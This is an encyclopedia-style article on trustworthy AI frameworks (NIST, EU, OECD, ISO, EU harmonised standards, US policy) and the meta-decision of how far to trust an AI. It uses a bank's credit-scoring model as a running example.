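# Trustworthy AI frameworks and the decision of what to entrust to AI

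## Trust, trustworthiness and the meta-decision

Trustworthy AI is the usual name for artificial intelligence that people would be right to depend on. Governments, standards bodies and researchers have published many frameworks that name the properties a system should have, such as accuracy, fairness and transparency, and explain how to pursue or check them. A second line of work concerns two earlier decisions. Before anyone acts on an AI system's output, someone has to decide how much weight it deserves. Someone, often a different person, also has to decide whether an AI should be making that kind of decision at all. These are meta-decisions, or decisions about how a decision will be made.

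Much of the confusion comes from the word "trust", which in everyday English can mean a feeling, a merit or a habit of use. The example of a bank that uses a model to decide on loan applications makes these meanings easier to keep apart.

### The bank's model

When a woman applies for a loan, the bank most wants to know the chance that she will default, that is, fail to pay the money back. A programmer could write rules for this by hand, such as refusing anyone who earns below a certain amount or who missed a payment last year. With a learned model, nobody writes the rules. An algorithm searches the records of many thousands of past loans, including how each one ended, for the pattern that best predicts the outcome. Wu, Li and Bouvry (2023), in *Survey of Trustworthy AI*, list this difference first among their reasons why it is hard to know how much to trust a machine's result. Two of their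 other reasons also apply to the bank. The model picks up whatever went along with default in the past, which may not be what caused it, and its predictions are only good if the future resembles the past.

A learned model can be simple enough to understand. The standard tool in consumer lending is logistic regression, which gives each fact about the applicant a weight, adds the weights and converts the total into a probability. The weights come from the data, but a clerk can read them and see, for example, how many points an applicant gains for ten years in the same job or loses for a credit card at its limit. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) attributes the long use of these scorecards in regulated lending partly to that readability. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025)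 compared logistic regression with five methods built on decision trees, which are branching sequences of questions about the applicant. Random forests and two kinds of boosting, all of which combine many trees, consistently predicted better than both logistic regression and the single tree.

Suppose the bank picks a model of that sort, with five hundred trees in it. It turns the applicant down and she asks why. The bank can print out every tree, but the printout is not a reason that anyone could use. Her income raises the score in some trees and lowers it in others, depending on her rent or how many cards she holds, and the result is the sum of five hundred such small adjustments. This is what people mean by an opaque model, or a black box. The usual remedy is to run a second procedure afterwards that divides the prediction among the facts that went into it, such as income and card debt.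 *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* notes that such explanations can change materially when the data or the sampling changes slightly, which is a particular worry where a lender must give written reasons for a refusal. Two women with nearly the same file could get letters that give different reasons.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when they could lose something if it fails. Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that there is no trust without risk, using credit scoring as an example. A loan officer who relies on the score risks lending to someone who defaults, and the applicant, if she has any choice in the matter, risks a refusal or a higher interest rate that she does not deserve.

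A system, or the organisation behind it, is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property.

Reliance, unlike either of these, means acting on a system's output, whatever one feels about the system. The philosopher Annette Baier held that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed. In the standard example, an alarm clock that fails to ring annoys its owner but does not betray her. Many philosophers reserve the word "trust" for relations in which betrayal is possible, which makes trust in a machine an awkward idea. An applicant who discovers that the bank has been padding her interest rate will feel betrayed by the bank rather than by its decision-tree model. This is one reason to apply the term "trustworthiness" to the organisation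 as well as the model.

Each of the three can occur without the other two. For reliance on its own there is a real and grim case, though the system was ordinary accounting software and not AI. From about 1999 the British Post Office put its branches onto a system called Horizon. Some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, already knew that it could show losses that had never happened, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). The postmasters who ran the branches began to complain almost at once. They had to work with Horizon all the same, and for years the Post Office used its figures to hold them liable for missing money and to prosecute them. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people. The postmasters relied every day on a system that many of them did not trust and that did not deserve it. (Whether the Post Office itself trusted Horizon is a harder question, since the Inquiry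 found that a number of its senior staff knew, or should have known, about the errors.)

People can trust a model that is neither trustworthy nor in use. A loan officer might watch a demonstration of a scoring model with an attractive interface and become willing to stake his lending record on it, even though its predictions are no better than chance and the bank never installs it. Something similar happens in practice. Jacovi and Miller cite a medical case in which the interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. A model can also be trustworthy without being trusted or used. Another bank might have a sound, well-tested model, but its loan officers distrust anything a computer produces and still decide by feel.

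Surveys of the public show a milder split between use and trust. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% of American adults had used AI to research a topic, while 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found that 66% of respondents across 47 countries used AI regularly and 46% were willing to trust it. The figures in each pair come from different questions, and a person who uses a chatbot and then checks the answer is behaving sensibly. Still, the gaps are large enough to make use a poor proxy for trust. There is also experimental evidence, cited in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), that the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on an AI but not how much they trusted it.

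More trust is not necessarily better. Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring how much people trust the model, making the model worse or better, and measuring their trust again. If the loan officer's trust doesn't change when the predictions get much worse, it was based on something else, such as an attractive interface. The corresponding goal for reliance is "appropriate reliance", which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) explains as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Overreliance is following the output when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been better, while underreliance is rejecting correct advice.

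### Trusting a system to do what?

People rarely trust someone with everything; they might trust a dentist with their teeth but not with their tax return. Jacovi and Miller apply this to AI through the idea of a contract, which states how a model is supposed to behave. On their account, a model is trustworthy only with respect to some contract. The bank's model might fulfil the contract "rank applicants correctly by risk" but break "treat men and women alike". The official lists of properties can serve as lists of such contracts. Ten properties recur, and the definitions below draw mostly on *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) from NIST, the American standards agency.

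- Accuracy is the closeness of a system's outputs to the truth, here the match between predicted and actual defaults.
- Reliability is performing as required, without failure, over a given time and under given conditions, so that the model works as well in October as it did in March on the same sort of applicant.
- Robustness is keeping that performance up when circumstances change, for instance when a recession arrives or the bank starts lending to students.
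- Safety means that the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Security is protection against unauthorised access and attack, including by someone who tampers with the records from which the model learns.
- Privacy is people's control over information about themselves, including what a model could infer about them, such as an illness from payments to a pharmacy.
- Fairness is the treatment of people and groups without harmful bias or discrimination, though cultures and individuals differ over what that requires.
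- Transparency is the availability of information about the system and its outputs to the people who deal with it, beginning with the fact that a model scored them at all.
- Explainability is the possibility of giving a person an understandable account of how the system arrived at an output.
- Accountability is the expectation that particular people or organisations will make sure the system works properly, show that they have done so, and answer for it when it does not.

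The properties depend on one another, but having one does not guarantee the others. NIST holds that accountability presupposes transparency, since nobody can hold a bank accountable for a model they know nothing about. But a bank could publish every detail of a model that discriminates. Accuracy needs particular care in lending because defaults are rare. If 5% of borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is 95% accurate but useless, because it identifies none of the borrowers who will default.

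### Two meta-decisions

The term "meta-decision" has two senses, and writers switch between them. The first is the decision of how far to trust a given output. The survey by Wu and colleagues, which took the meta-decision as its theme and described it as "deciding how to decide", is closest to this sense. At the bank, the loan officer makes this decision. Suppose the bank lends to anyone whose predicted chance of default is below ten per cent, and the model predicts twelve per cent for this applicant. The officer knows that she is a nurse whose file is thin because she has just come back from two years' work abroad, and must decide how much the twelve per cent should count.

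That depends partly on calibration, which is how closely the model's stated confidence matches actual frequency. If the model is well calibrated, about twelve in a hundred of the applicants to whom it gives a twelve per cent chance of default will default. It also depends on whether the past loans included people like her. *CredWise* (2026), a design for a credit-risk system, starts from the premise that the person deciding may need more than a predicted probability. They may also need to see how reliable the figure is, why the model produced it and what further evidence bears on the case.

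To decide when to trust a model, a user needs some way to tell the cases where it is reliable from those where it isn't, and its average record doesn't provide this. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that is right only half the time, no better than chance, but whose errors follow a pattern. For example, a bank's model might be right about nine in ten salaried applicants and one in ten self-employed applicants, with equal numbers of each. A loan officer who knows only the average should ignore the model, but one who knows the pattern can follow its predictions for salaried applicants and reverse them for the self-employed.

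In the second sense, the question is which decisions an AI should make at all. At the bank, the board decides this long before the nurse walks in. The board could leave every decision with the officers and give them the model's score as advice. It could delegate, which means handing a kind of decision to the model, wholly or within limits. For example, the model might approve small loans by itself but never refuse anyone. Or the board could add deferral, so that the model decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a person. NIST makes everyone who builds or uses an AI system jointly responsible for determining whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool for the purpose.

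A good answer to the officer's question does not settle the board's. Missing a default costs a bank far more than wrongly predicting one, so a board that looks only at the bank's losses will set a strict cut-off and turn away some people who would have repaid. A perfectly calibrated model would apply that cut-off as the board intended. The bank's calculation leaves out the harm to the people turned away, and the bank never finds out which of them would have repaid. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about a health insurer that scores its customers' risk of illness. A customer may have good reason to distrust the score, even if independent agencies have certified the system, because the insurer profits from overestimating the risk.

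Ordinary people also seem to separate the two questions. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans what they would prefer if an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, and 81% wanted both the AI and a human. That could be rational, since the two together might do better than either alone, but it suggests that most people would not hand the decision over to an AI just because it is more accurate.

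The dependence also runs the other way. If the board delegates refusals entirely, no officer will wonder about the nurse's twelve per cent, and anyone with questions about single outputs has to ask them beforehand, about the model as a whole.

There are five competing views on these questions. The first is that trustworthiness is a set of properties to be specified and checked. The second is that trusting an AI is itself a decision, with its own evidence and stakes. The third is that AI should decide wherever it decides better than people do, and the fourth is that some decisions should be reserved for people even then. The fifth is that trustworthy AI should not be a goal. The disagreement depends largely on whether anyone can measure the properties of trustworthiness well enough to rely on the results, whether one system can have them all together, and whether people judge well when to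 rely on AI.

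## The view that trustworthiness is a set of properties

Most official documents on trustworthy AI are based on the view that a trustworthy system is one with certain properties, and that the way to get such a system is to list those properties and check for them. The case for this approach is mainly practical.

Suppose the bank buys its scoring model from a vendor. A promise that the model is "trustworthy" commits the vendor to nothing specific, but the contract could require the model to be calibrated to within one percentage point, measured over enough loans for the figure to be stable. It could also require that error rates for men and women stay within a stated distance of each other, and that the vendor announce any change to the model a month ahead. The bank could then test the model on delivery and sue if the vendor later broke these terms. A regulator can write the same requirements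 into a rule, and an outside auditor can check them.

The nurse with little credit history cannot examine five hundred decision trees, and neither can most loan officers. They may not need to. People ride in lifts without assessing the cable themselves because an inspector has checked it against a list. They still have to trust the inspector, but it is easier to monitor a few inspectors than every lift.

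Lists also cover properties that the people who build and sell systems may neglect. A team whose bonus depends on predicting defaults will check accuracy closely, but probably nobody on it is responsible for considering what an applicant's pharmacy payments reveal. A vendor will advertise whichever property its model does best on, and a list that someone else drew up beforehand stops the vendor from choosing the criteria. Even a short list might have helped in the Horizon scandal. A rule that the supplier must disclose known errors to anyone accused on the basis of its figures would have needed no new science. The companies might not have obeyed such a rule, but supporters of this view would reply that this is why lists need enforcement.

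The AI terminology standard from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". Under this definition, a merit that nobody could verify would not count. Careful supporters hold only that the lack of a property is a reason not to depend on a system, and that people are more likely to notice the lack if the property has a name. They do not claim that a system that passes every check deserves unlimited trust.

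### The main lists

Four lists come up repeatedly. One is in the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019 by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, 52 experts appointed by the European Commission. The group drew four ethical principles from the fundamental rights in EU law (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and turned them into seven requirements. It then wrote questions that organisations could use to assess themselves against each requirement.

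The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted five principles a month later and revised them in 2024. The United States and other governments have signed up to them. NIST, the American standards agency, published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023. Congress had ordered the framework, which is voluntary and lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST wrote it after three workshops and two rounds of public comment on drafts. ISO/IEC 22989 is a vocabulary that sets no requirements, but other standards use its terms.

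| Property | EU expert group (2019) | OECD (2019, revised 2024) | NIST (2023) | ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | Part of "technical robustness and safety" | No principle of its own | "Valid and reliable", the base for the rest | Reliability is a defined term |
| Robustness, safety, security | One requirement | One principle | Safety alone; security with resilience; robustness under validity | Separate ideas |
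| Privacy | A requirement, with data governance | Part of the principle on rights and democratic values | A characteristic | An example in the definition of trustworthiness |
| Fairness | A requirement, with diversity and non-discrimination | Part of the principle on rights | "Fair with harmful bias managed" | Bias is a defined term |
| Transparency and explainability | One requirement | One principle | Transparency with accountability; explainability with interpretability | Separate terms |
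| Accountability | A requirement | A principle | Paired with transparency | A defined term |
| Human oversight | The first requirement, with human agency | A safeguard within the principle on rights | Not a characteristic | Controllability comes closest |
| Society and environment | A requirement | The first principle, with inclusive growth | Not a characteristic | No defined term |

Only the European group makes human oversight a requirement of its own, and it lists that requirement first. NIST treats oversight as something an organisation does about a risk, for instance where a system cannot detect or correct its own errors. A lender that decides every loan automatically with an accurate, fair and well-documented model could make a decent case under each of NIST's seven headings without mentioning any human role in its decisions. To meet the first European requirement, it would have to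 explain how people keep the model under control.

The EU and OECD lists give surprisingly little weight to accuracy, which only NIST puts first. The European guidelines include it as one of several matters under robustness and safety, and the OECD has no principle for it. Yet if the nurse would have repaid, her first complaint against the bank is that the model was wrong about her.

The OECD's list is the broadest in scope. Its first principle concerns inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, and its second covers the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. Since 2024 the second has also mentioned misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies. Governments can reasonably want these things from a technology as a whole, but a bank would struggle to write them into a contract for one scoring model, and nobody could tell whether a given model had brought about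 inclusive growth.

The ISO/IEC vocabulary reflects its origins in computer engineering. Its examples of what makes a system trustworthy include availability, integrity and authenticity, which are old concerns of information security and aren't headings in any of the other lists. Its definition also doesn't specify whose expectations count. The bank's shareholders and its applicants are both stakeholders, but they expect different things from the cut-off.

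Two lists can also use the same word for different things. The European group's "technical robustness" includes accuracy, reliability and resistance to attack. NIST defines robustness more narrowly and puts attacks mostly under security. If a bank tells a European regulator and an American partner that its model is robust, it is making two different claims and may have evidence for only one.

Conversely, NIST separates ideas that most people treat as one. Transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability how the system reached its decision, and interpretability why, in terms that mean something to the user. For the nurse, the "what" is that a model scored her on Tuesday, using her credit file. The "how" is the effect that her rent, her cards and her missing two years had on the score in the model's decision trees. The "why" is that the model had learned from past loans to treat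 a thin file as risky. She could learn only from the "why" that evidence of her work abroad might help.

### How NIST arranges its list

Unlike a plain list, NIST's diagram of the seven characteristics does not give them all the same standing. Validity and reliability form the base for the others because NIST regards them as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. Accountability and transparency run vertically along the side because they relate to all the others.

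The bank's model shows why validity is the base. Validation, in the ISO definition that NIST adopts, means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. If the model's scores are no better than chance, it hardly helps that the bank stores them securely, explains them and treats men and women equally. NIST lists systems that are secure, private and transparent but inaccurate as undesirable.

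Transparency stands at the side because it supplies the evidence for the other properties. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether an opaque model is fair or secure, and harder still to keep checking as it changes. Accountability gives somebody a reason to examine that evidence. NIST adds that both properties concern the organisation and its surroundings as well as the system, which fits the applicant who feels betrayed by the bank rather than by its model.

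If transparency is mainly a means of checking the other properties, then publishing a great deal about a model lets others find out whether a lender deserves trust but does not itself earn that trust. NIST does not draw out this consequence of the arrangement.

NIST builds a procedure around the list, with four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. At the bank, governing would mean deciding who is responsible for the model and making sure that person has the authority to stop it. Mapping would mean working out who applies for these loans and who could be harmed by a wrong score. The bank would then measure by testing the model on those people and manage by acting on the results. Governing continues throughout, while the bank can repeat the other three functions for each system and at each stage of its life.

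The NIST framework sets no pass mark, so strictly speaking nobody can fail it. It leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement and does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. NIST holds that development and use should stop when risks are unacceptable, until someone can manage them, but the organisation, or the law it works under, decides what counts as unacceptable. Two banks could both follow the framework faithfully even if one accepted four times as many wrongful refusals as the other. NIST has a good reason not to set thresholds, since the same framework has to serve hospitals, carmakers and two-person start-ups, and no single error rate would suit them all. But the strongest claims for the view, that properties can be written into contracts and courts can enforce them, depend on someone else setting those thresholds.

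### Attempts to unify the lists

If every organization wrote its own list of properties, a vendor could choose the list that was easiest to satisfy. Several researchers have therefore asked whether the lists share a core set of properties.

In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls (2019) compared six prominent documents, including the Asilomar AI Principles and a report by a committee of the British House of Lords. They counted 47 principles and found that most fitted four long familiar from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, and justice. They added a fifth, explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for how it works. Like NIST's upright bar, explicability supports the other four, because people cannot judge whether a system does good or harm without some idea of what it is doing.

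For *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena searched systematically for guidelines from companies, governments and other organisations. The search yielded 84 documents, which they coded by hand, and the codes fell into eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoidance of harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Less common principles included freedom and autonomy (34), sustainability (14) and solidarity (6).

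The table gives the property view some support, because organisations with very different interests keep naming the few principles at the top. But the counts overstate how much they agree. A document is counted under fairness whether it means equal error rates, equal access or only obedience to the law. Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines differed widely in what they meant by each principle, why it was important and who should act on it. More than a third of the documents came from the United States and Britain, and African and South American countries had no guidelines of their own in the sample.

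The lists also did not arise independently. Floridi sat on the European expert group, whose four principles closely resemble four of the five in his paper with Cowls. When later authors read earlier lists and the same experts serve on several committees, repetition is weak evidence that anyone has discovered what trustworthiness consists of. It is better evidence that the people who write such lists found one another's wording acceptable, which may be more useful to know for a standard.

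*A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, lists about 150 properties, compared with five above and ten in Wu and colleagues' work. Newman built it as a companion to NIST's framework and connected each property to NIST's characteristics. She arranged the properties by the stage in a system's life at which they matter, from planning and design through data collection, model building and testing to deployment, monitoring and the people the system affects.

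Ordering the list by stage makes it usable despite its length. From the word "fairness" alone, nobody at the bank would know what to do. When fairness is split by stage, the planning team has to ask whether a refusal should ever be automatic, and the data team has to ask whether the past loans include people who have worked abroad. The testers compare error rates between groups, and after launch someone watches whether those rates drift. Each question goes to a particular person or team while the answer can still change something, so the bank can look for the gap in its data before the nurse receives her letter.

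The drawback of a detailed list is its length. A large bank can divide 150 properties among its departments, but a credit union with one analyst cannot, and people working through a long list are tempted to favour the items that are quick to tick. Five principles are too vague to check, while 150 properties are more than many organisations will check properly. The short list still suits a legislature deciding what it cares about, and the long one suits engineers, provided that somebody works out how to get from one to the other.

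### From list to standard

People in Europe are now working to make such a list precise. The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk systems, which include most systems for scoring individuals' credit, but it states those requirements in general terms. The European Commission explains that harmonised standards translate such requirements into technical specifications.

The Commission first asks the European standards organisations, here CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text with experts from industry, academia and civil society, who join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend only as observers. After the standard is published, the Commission reviews it and, if it matches the law, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the corresponding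 legal requirements, and the burden of proving otherwise falls on the authorities.

That presumption gives a written property legal weight. A lender in a dispute could point to the standard instead of having to persuade a court that its oversight arrangements were good. A committee's choice of wording can therefore settle what millions of applicants are entitled to, though few of them will ever read the standard.

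The Commission asked for standards in ten areas. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, gives their status in July 2026. The prefix "EN" marks a European standard, and "prEN" marks a draft.

| Area the Commission requested | Closest European document | Status, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
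| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Record keeping through logs | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281, for computer vision | In development |
| Robustness | None with that title among the major items | |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
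| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

Another draft, prEN 18283, covers bias, which is not named as one of the ten areas. The international series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks.

The three parts of prEN 18229 share the title "AI trustworthiness framework" and cover logging, transparency and human oversight. This is much less than the expert group meant by trustworthiness in 2019. Fairness, security and data quality now have their own documents, and logging has been added, though none of the four lists has a heading for it. The change makes sense because an inspector can check logging, transparency and oversight without first settling what fairness is. A log records which version of the model scored the nurse, when, and on what data. The inspector can also check whether the instructions for use tell the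 loan officer what the score means, and whether the officer can overrule it.

EN 18286, the only standard on the Commission's list that has been published, has even less to do with the model itself. It covers quality management, meaning how the provider runs its operations, including how it monitors a system after sale. The Commission asked for a new standard because it judged that the goals and definitions of the existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, did not match the AI Act's requirements. A provider certified under ISO/IEC 42001 therefore can't assume that it meets the European rules. A well-run provider can still produce a poor model, but EN 18286 makes it more likely that someone will notice and correct the problem.

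The law does not require checks for everything in the 2019 guidelines. Social and environmental well-being was a full requirement in the guidelines, but it is missing from the ten areas. JTC 21 has published a report on environmentally sustainable AI and is drafting a standard for measuring environmental impact, but this work is outside the set of standards that the Commission requested to support the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

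The United States has no comparable way to turn a list into a legal presumption. NIST's framework remains voluntary, although one commentator quoted by News From The States called the agency's work "the soft law before the hard law hits". NIST has begun to contribute directly to the standards process. In July 2026 it released what it calls a "zero draft" of guidance and templates for the documents that developers publish about their AI systems. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), the agency plans to give the finished draft to a standards organisation after public comment. Transparency would then have a standard form, so a bank choosing among three vendors could compare their documents directly.

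American lists get their force mostly from whoever has power over a particular industry. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks, has a framework for its bank examiners that covers AI in credit decisions, among other uses (OCC, 2026). It has sixteen components, including accountability, privacy, cybersecurity, testing and transparency. Fairness and explainability don't have their own headings, though the compliance component may well cover the laws against discrimination in lending. Because examiners can demand changes at a bank, they will probably matter more to it than any set of principles, and its managers will learn the headings on the examiners' list.

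### The list as a political choice

Events in Washington since 2025 make it hard to believe that listing the properties of trustworthy AI is a technical job that experts do better or worse.

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan recommends that NIST revise its framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The stated aim is to protect free speech and ensure that the AI the government buys reflects truth. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, similarly said in Nextgov's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and ‘ideological bias’* (2025) that AI systems should reflect "truth and objectivity, not top down ideological bias".

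On the same day, the President signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows agencies to buy only those large language models (the kind behind chatbots) whose developers followed two principles. The first, truth-seeking, covers factual accuracy and the admission of uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. New contracts must include both principles. A vendor that breaks them, fails to fix the problem in a reasonable time and loses the contract must pay the cost of removing the model. The order is a strong form of the property view because it makes purchases depend on named properties and penalises vendors for breaches.

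There is a serious case for the changes to NIST's framework. A voluntary framework works only if people across the political spectrum are willing to use it, and a large part of the American public regards DEI as a political programme. Elected officials are entitled to decide that a technical agency should not promote it. The administration also argues that such aims can damage accuracy, the property that NIST puts at the base. Its best example is Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 responded to requests for pictures of historical figures with some that showed the wrong race or sex. The order blames training that put DEI ahead of accuracy. Listing "misinformation" as a risk raises a different worry, because someone has to decide what counts as false. A government agency may be nudging companies to suppress lawful opinions by doing so.

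A list of properties becomes harder to use when it includes every good cause, such as limiting climate change. The electricity used to train the bank's model doesn't affect whether anyone should believe the nurse's figure of twelve per cent, though it is a fair subject for public policy.

Critics can note that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation, as *Trump's Plan for AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, points out. A 2024 companion document on generative AI does treat information integrity as a risk, and the administration may have had that in mind. The framework contains more to remove on diversity. NIST recommends teams that are diverse in background as well as discipline, on the practical grounds that such teams expose hidden assumptions about a technology and so find more problems. For example, someone who had worked abroad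 might have asked early on what the model would do with two missing years.

The word "equity" also appears in NIST's account of fairness, next to equality, harmful bias and discrimination, and an edit there could change the property itself. If a model is wrong about women twice as often as about men, that is a failure of accuracy as much as of fairness, and the bank will find it only by breaking the results down by group. NIST's advice on accuracy allows for that breakdown. A revision that discouraged it in the name of neutrality would make the framework worse at achieving the administration's stated goal. Dropping the advice on staffing but keeping the tests would do much less harm.

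Changing the list by political instruction also has a drawback, whichever party gives the instruction. Legislators of both parties had praised the framework at congressional hearings as clear and nonpartisan, News From The States reported. Companies that built their procedures around it now have reason to expect another rewrite after another election. But the 2023 text was not free of politics either. Including equity and leaving human oversight off the list of characteristics were choices, as was the OECD governments' addition of misinformation in 2024. Experts can establish whether a model has a property, but which properties the public should insist on depends partly on what people value.

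NIST appears to have published no revised text of the framework by early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the Action Plan's instruction. Its website quotes the instruction under a notice that a revised version is in progress. In April 2026 the agency also released a concept note for a version tailored to critical infrastructure, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*.

According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an administration order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" but leaves the existing legal definitions alone for now. The OCC's framework for bank examiners uses the new term, so a credit model may now count as super intelligence even if it predicts defaults no better than before. NIST has retitled its main page on AI, but the page still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under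 its old name. The current version of that framework available to banks is still the 2023 text, including the disputed passages.

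## The view that trusting an AI is itself a decision

A bank could run every test that NIST's framework suggests and still not know what to do about the nurse. The tests might show that the model ranks applicants well, treats men and women alike and gives probabilities that match the bank's records. Someone still has to judge whether those results are good enough for the purpose, and whether they apply to the nurse, who has just spent two years abroad. On the second view, trusting an AI system means making this kind of judgement. It is a decision made on incomplete evidence with something at stake, and people can make it well or badly.

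Suppose the bank earns $1,000 if the nurse repays her loan and loses $9,000 if she defaults. It then breaks even when her chance of default is 10%, which would explain its cut-off. At the model's estimate of 12%, lending to her loses $200 on average (0.88 × 1,000 − 0.12 × 9,000). If the loan officer is right that her thin file makes her look riskier than she is, and the true figure is 8%, lending to her earns $200 on average. The model's estimate is the same in both cases, so the decision to lend depends on how far the officer believes it.

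Wu and colleagues apply the idea to strategic decisions, such as a large investment or a company's five-year plan. A manager who takes advice from an opaque model can't follow its reasoning, the results of the decision may take years to arrive, and the other evidence may be contradictory. The manager therefore has to make a meta-decision about how far to trust the model before making the main decision.

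### Trust as something people choose

Wu and colleagues took the idea that trust is a decision from *Creating Trust*, an essay on business ethics by Flores and Solomon (1998). Flores and Solomon described trust as a set of practices that people keep up by choosing whether to trust, rather than a substance that a company or society has or lacks. They considered trust a partly voluntary emotion for which people are responsible.

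The essay's abstract names four kinds of trust. As Wu and colleagues explain them, simple trust has never been in doubt, like a small child's trust in its parents. Basic trust is what people take for granted, such as their physical safety in a peaceful country. Blind trust is stubborn and involves some self-deception. Authentic trust balances trust and distrust, so a person sees the risks and goes ahead anyway. Wu and colleagues credit the essay with a fifth kind, articulate trust, which people spell out in an agreement they have some means of enforcing.

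Distrust can be blind as well. Flores and Solomon use the example of Othello, whose growing distrust of Desdemona is as blind as his trust in Iago. At the bank, an officer who ignores every score is no more careful than one who accepts them all.

One objection to calling trust a choice is that people cannot simply decide what to believe. The officer can decide whether to act on the twelve per cent figure, which is reliance, but cannot decide to believe that it is right. Flores and Solomon have a partial answer, because people can shape their trust over time through what they promise and what they pay attention to. Their later book, *Building Trust*, calls trust an emotional skill. The officer can choose to look up how the model did on earlier applicants with thin files, and will probably trust it more or less as a result. So the view seems most defensible as a claim that people choose which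 evidence to look for and whether to rely on the output.

### The taxonomy

Wu and colleagues organized these kinds of trust into a five-level taxonomy. They modelled its structure on the work of David Marr, a neuroscientist who held that a full explanation of vision has to cover what the visual system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out that procedure.

| Level | What it contains | Example at the bank |
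|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The purpose of the decision and the values behind it | Lend to more people with thin files without raising losses |
| 3 domains | Articulate, authentic and basic trust | Articulate trust, written into the vendor's contract |
| 10 dimensions | Properties that serve as measures of trust | Fairness |
| 33 implementation models | General approaches to a property | Correcting bias at some stage of building or using the model |
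| 106 schemes | Particular tools | Equalised odds, which adjusts decisions so that error rates match across groups |

The ten dimensions fall into three classes, each loosely tied to a domain of trust. The justice class goes with articulate trust and contains explainability, fairness and generalizability, which is how well a model's results carry over to new settings. The security class goes with authentic trust because it concerns risks that people know about and accept. It contains privacy, data governance, safety and accountability. The dependence class contains reproducibility, reliability and sustainability. It goes with basic trust because people tend to assume, without saying so, that the same data will give the same result. Accuracy, which NIST puts at the base of its list, is not a separate dimension.

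Most of the survey's detail is in the lower two levels. Under privacy, for example, it covers federated learning, in which several banks could train a shared model without pooling their customers' records. Each bank trains on its own data and sends only the model settings to a central server. Those settings can still leak information, so one scheme adds random noise to them, which can make the model worse, and another encrypts them, which slows training. The survey also describes a private method for training boosted trees, the kind of model the bank might use. It took 2.33 times as long as ordinary training on average and 3.62 times at worst.

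To find this material, Wu and colleagues gathered more than a thousand papers, reports and books. They used text-mining software to pick out the most relevant, assessed their quality, and kept roughly a hundred papers, updating the selection as they went. They combined this process with PRISMA, a 27-item checklist for systematic reviews. They then grouped the techniques by overall similarity, as some biologists classify organisms by their features rather than their ancestry.

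This method is partly circular. A paper was included only if its topic fell within the taxonomy's three domains and ten dimensions, so the search could find techniques that fit the taxonomy but was unlikely to reveal a missing eleventh dimension.

### Ethical theories and paradoxes

Wu and colleagues put three ethical theories at the top of the taxonomy to shape its objectives, because an algorithm can find patterns in data but can't determine which patterns matter. In utilitarianism, the standard for a decision is its total benefits and harms. In duty-based ethics, which they take from Kant, it is whether people treat others as they would want to be treated. In natural law ethics, which they trace to Aristotle, it is what helps human beings flourish.

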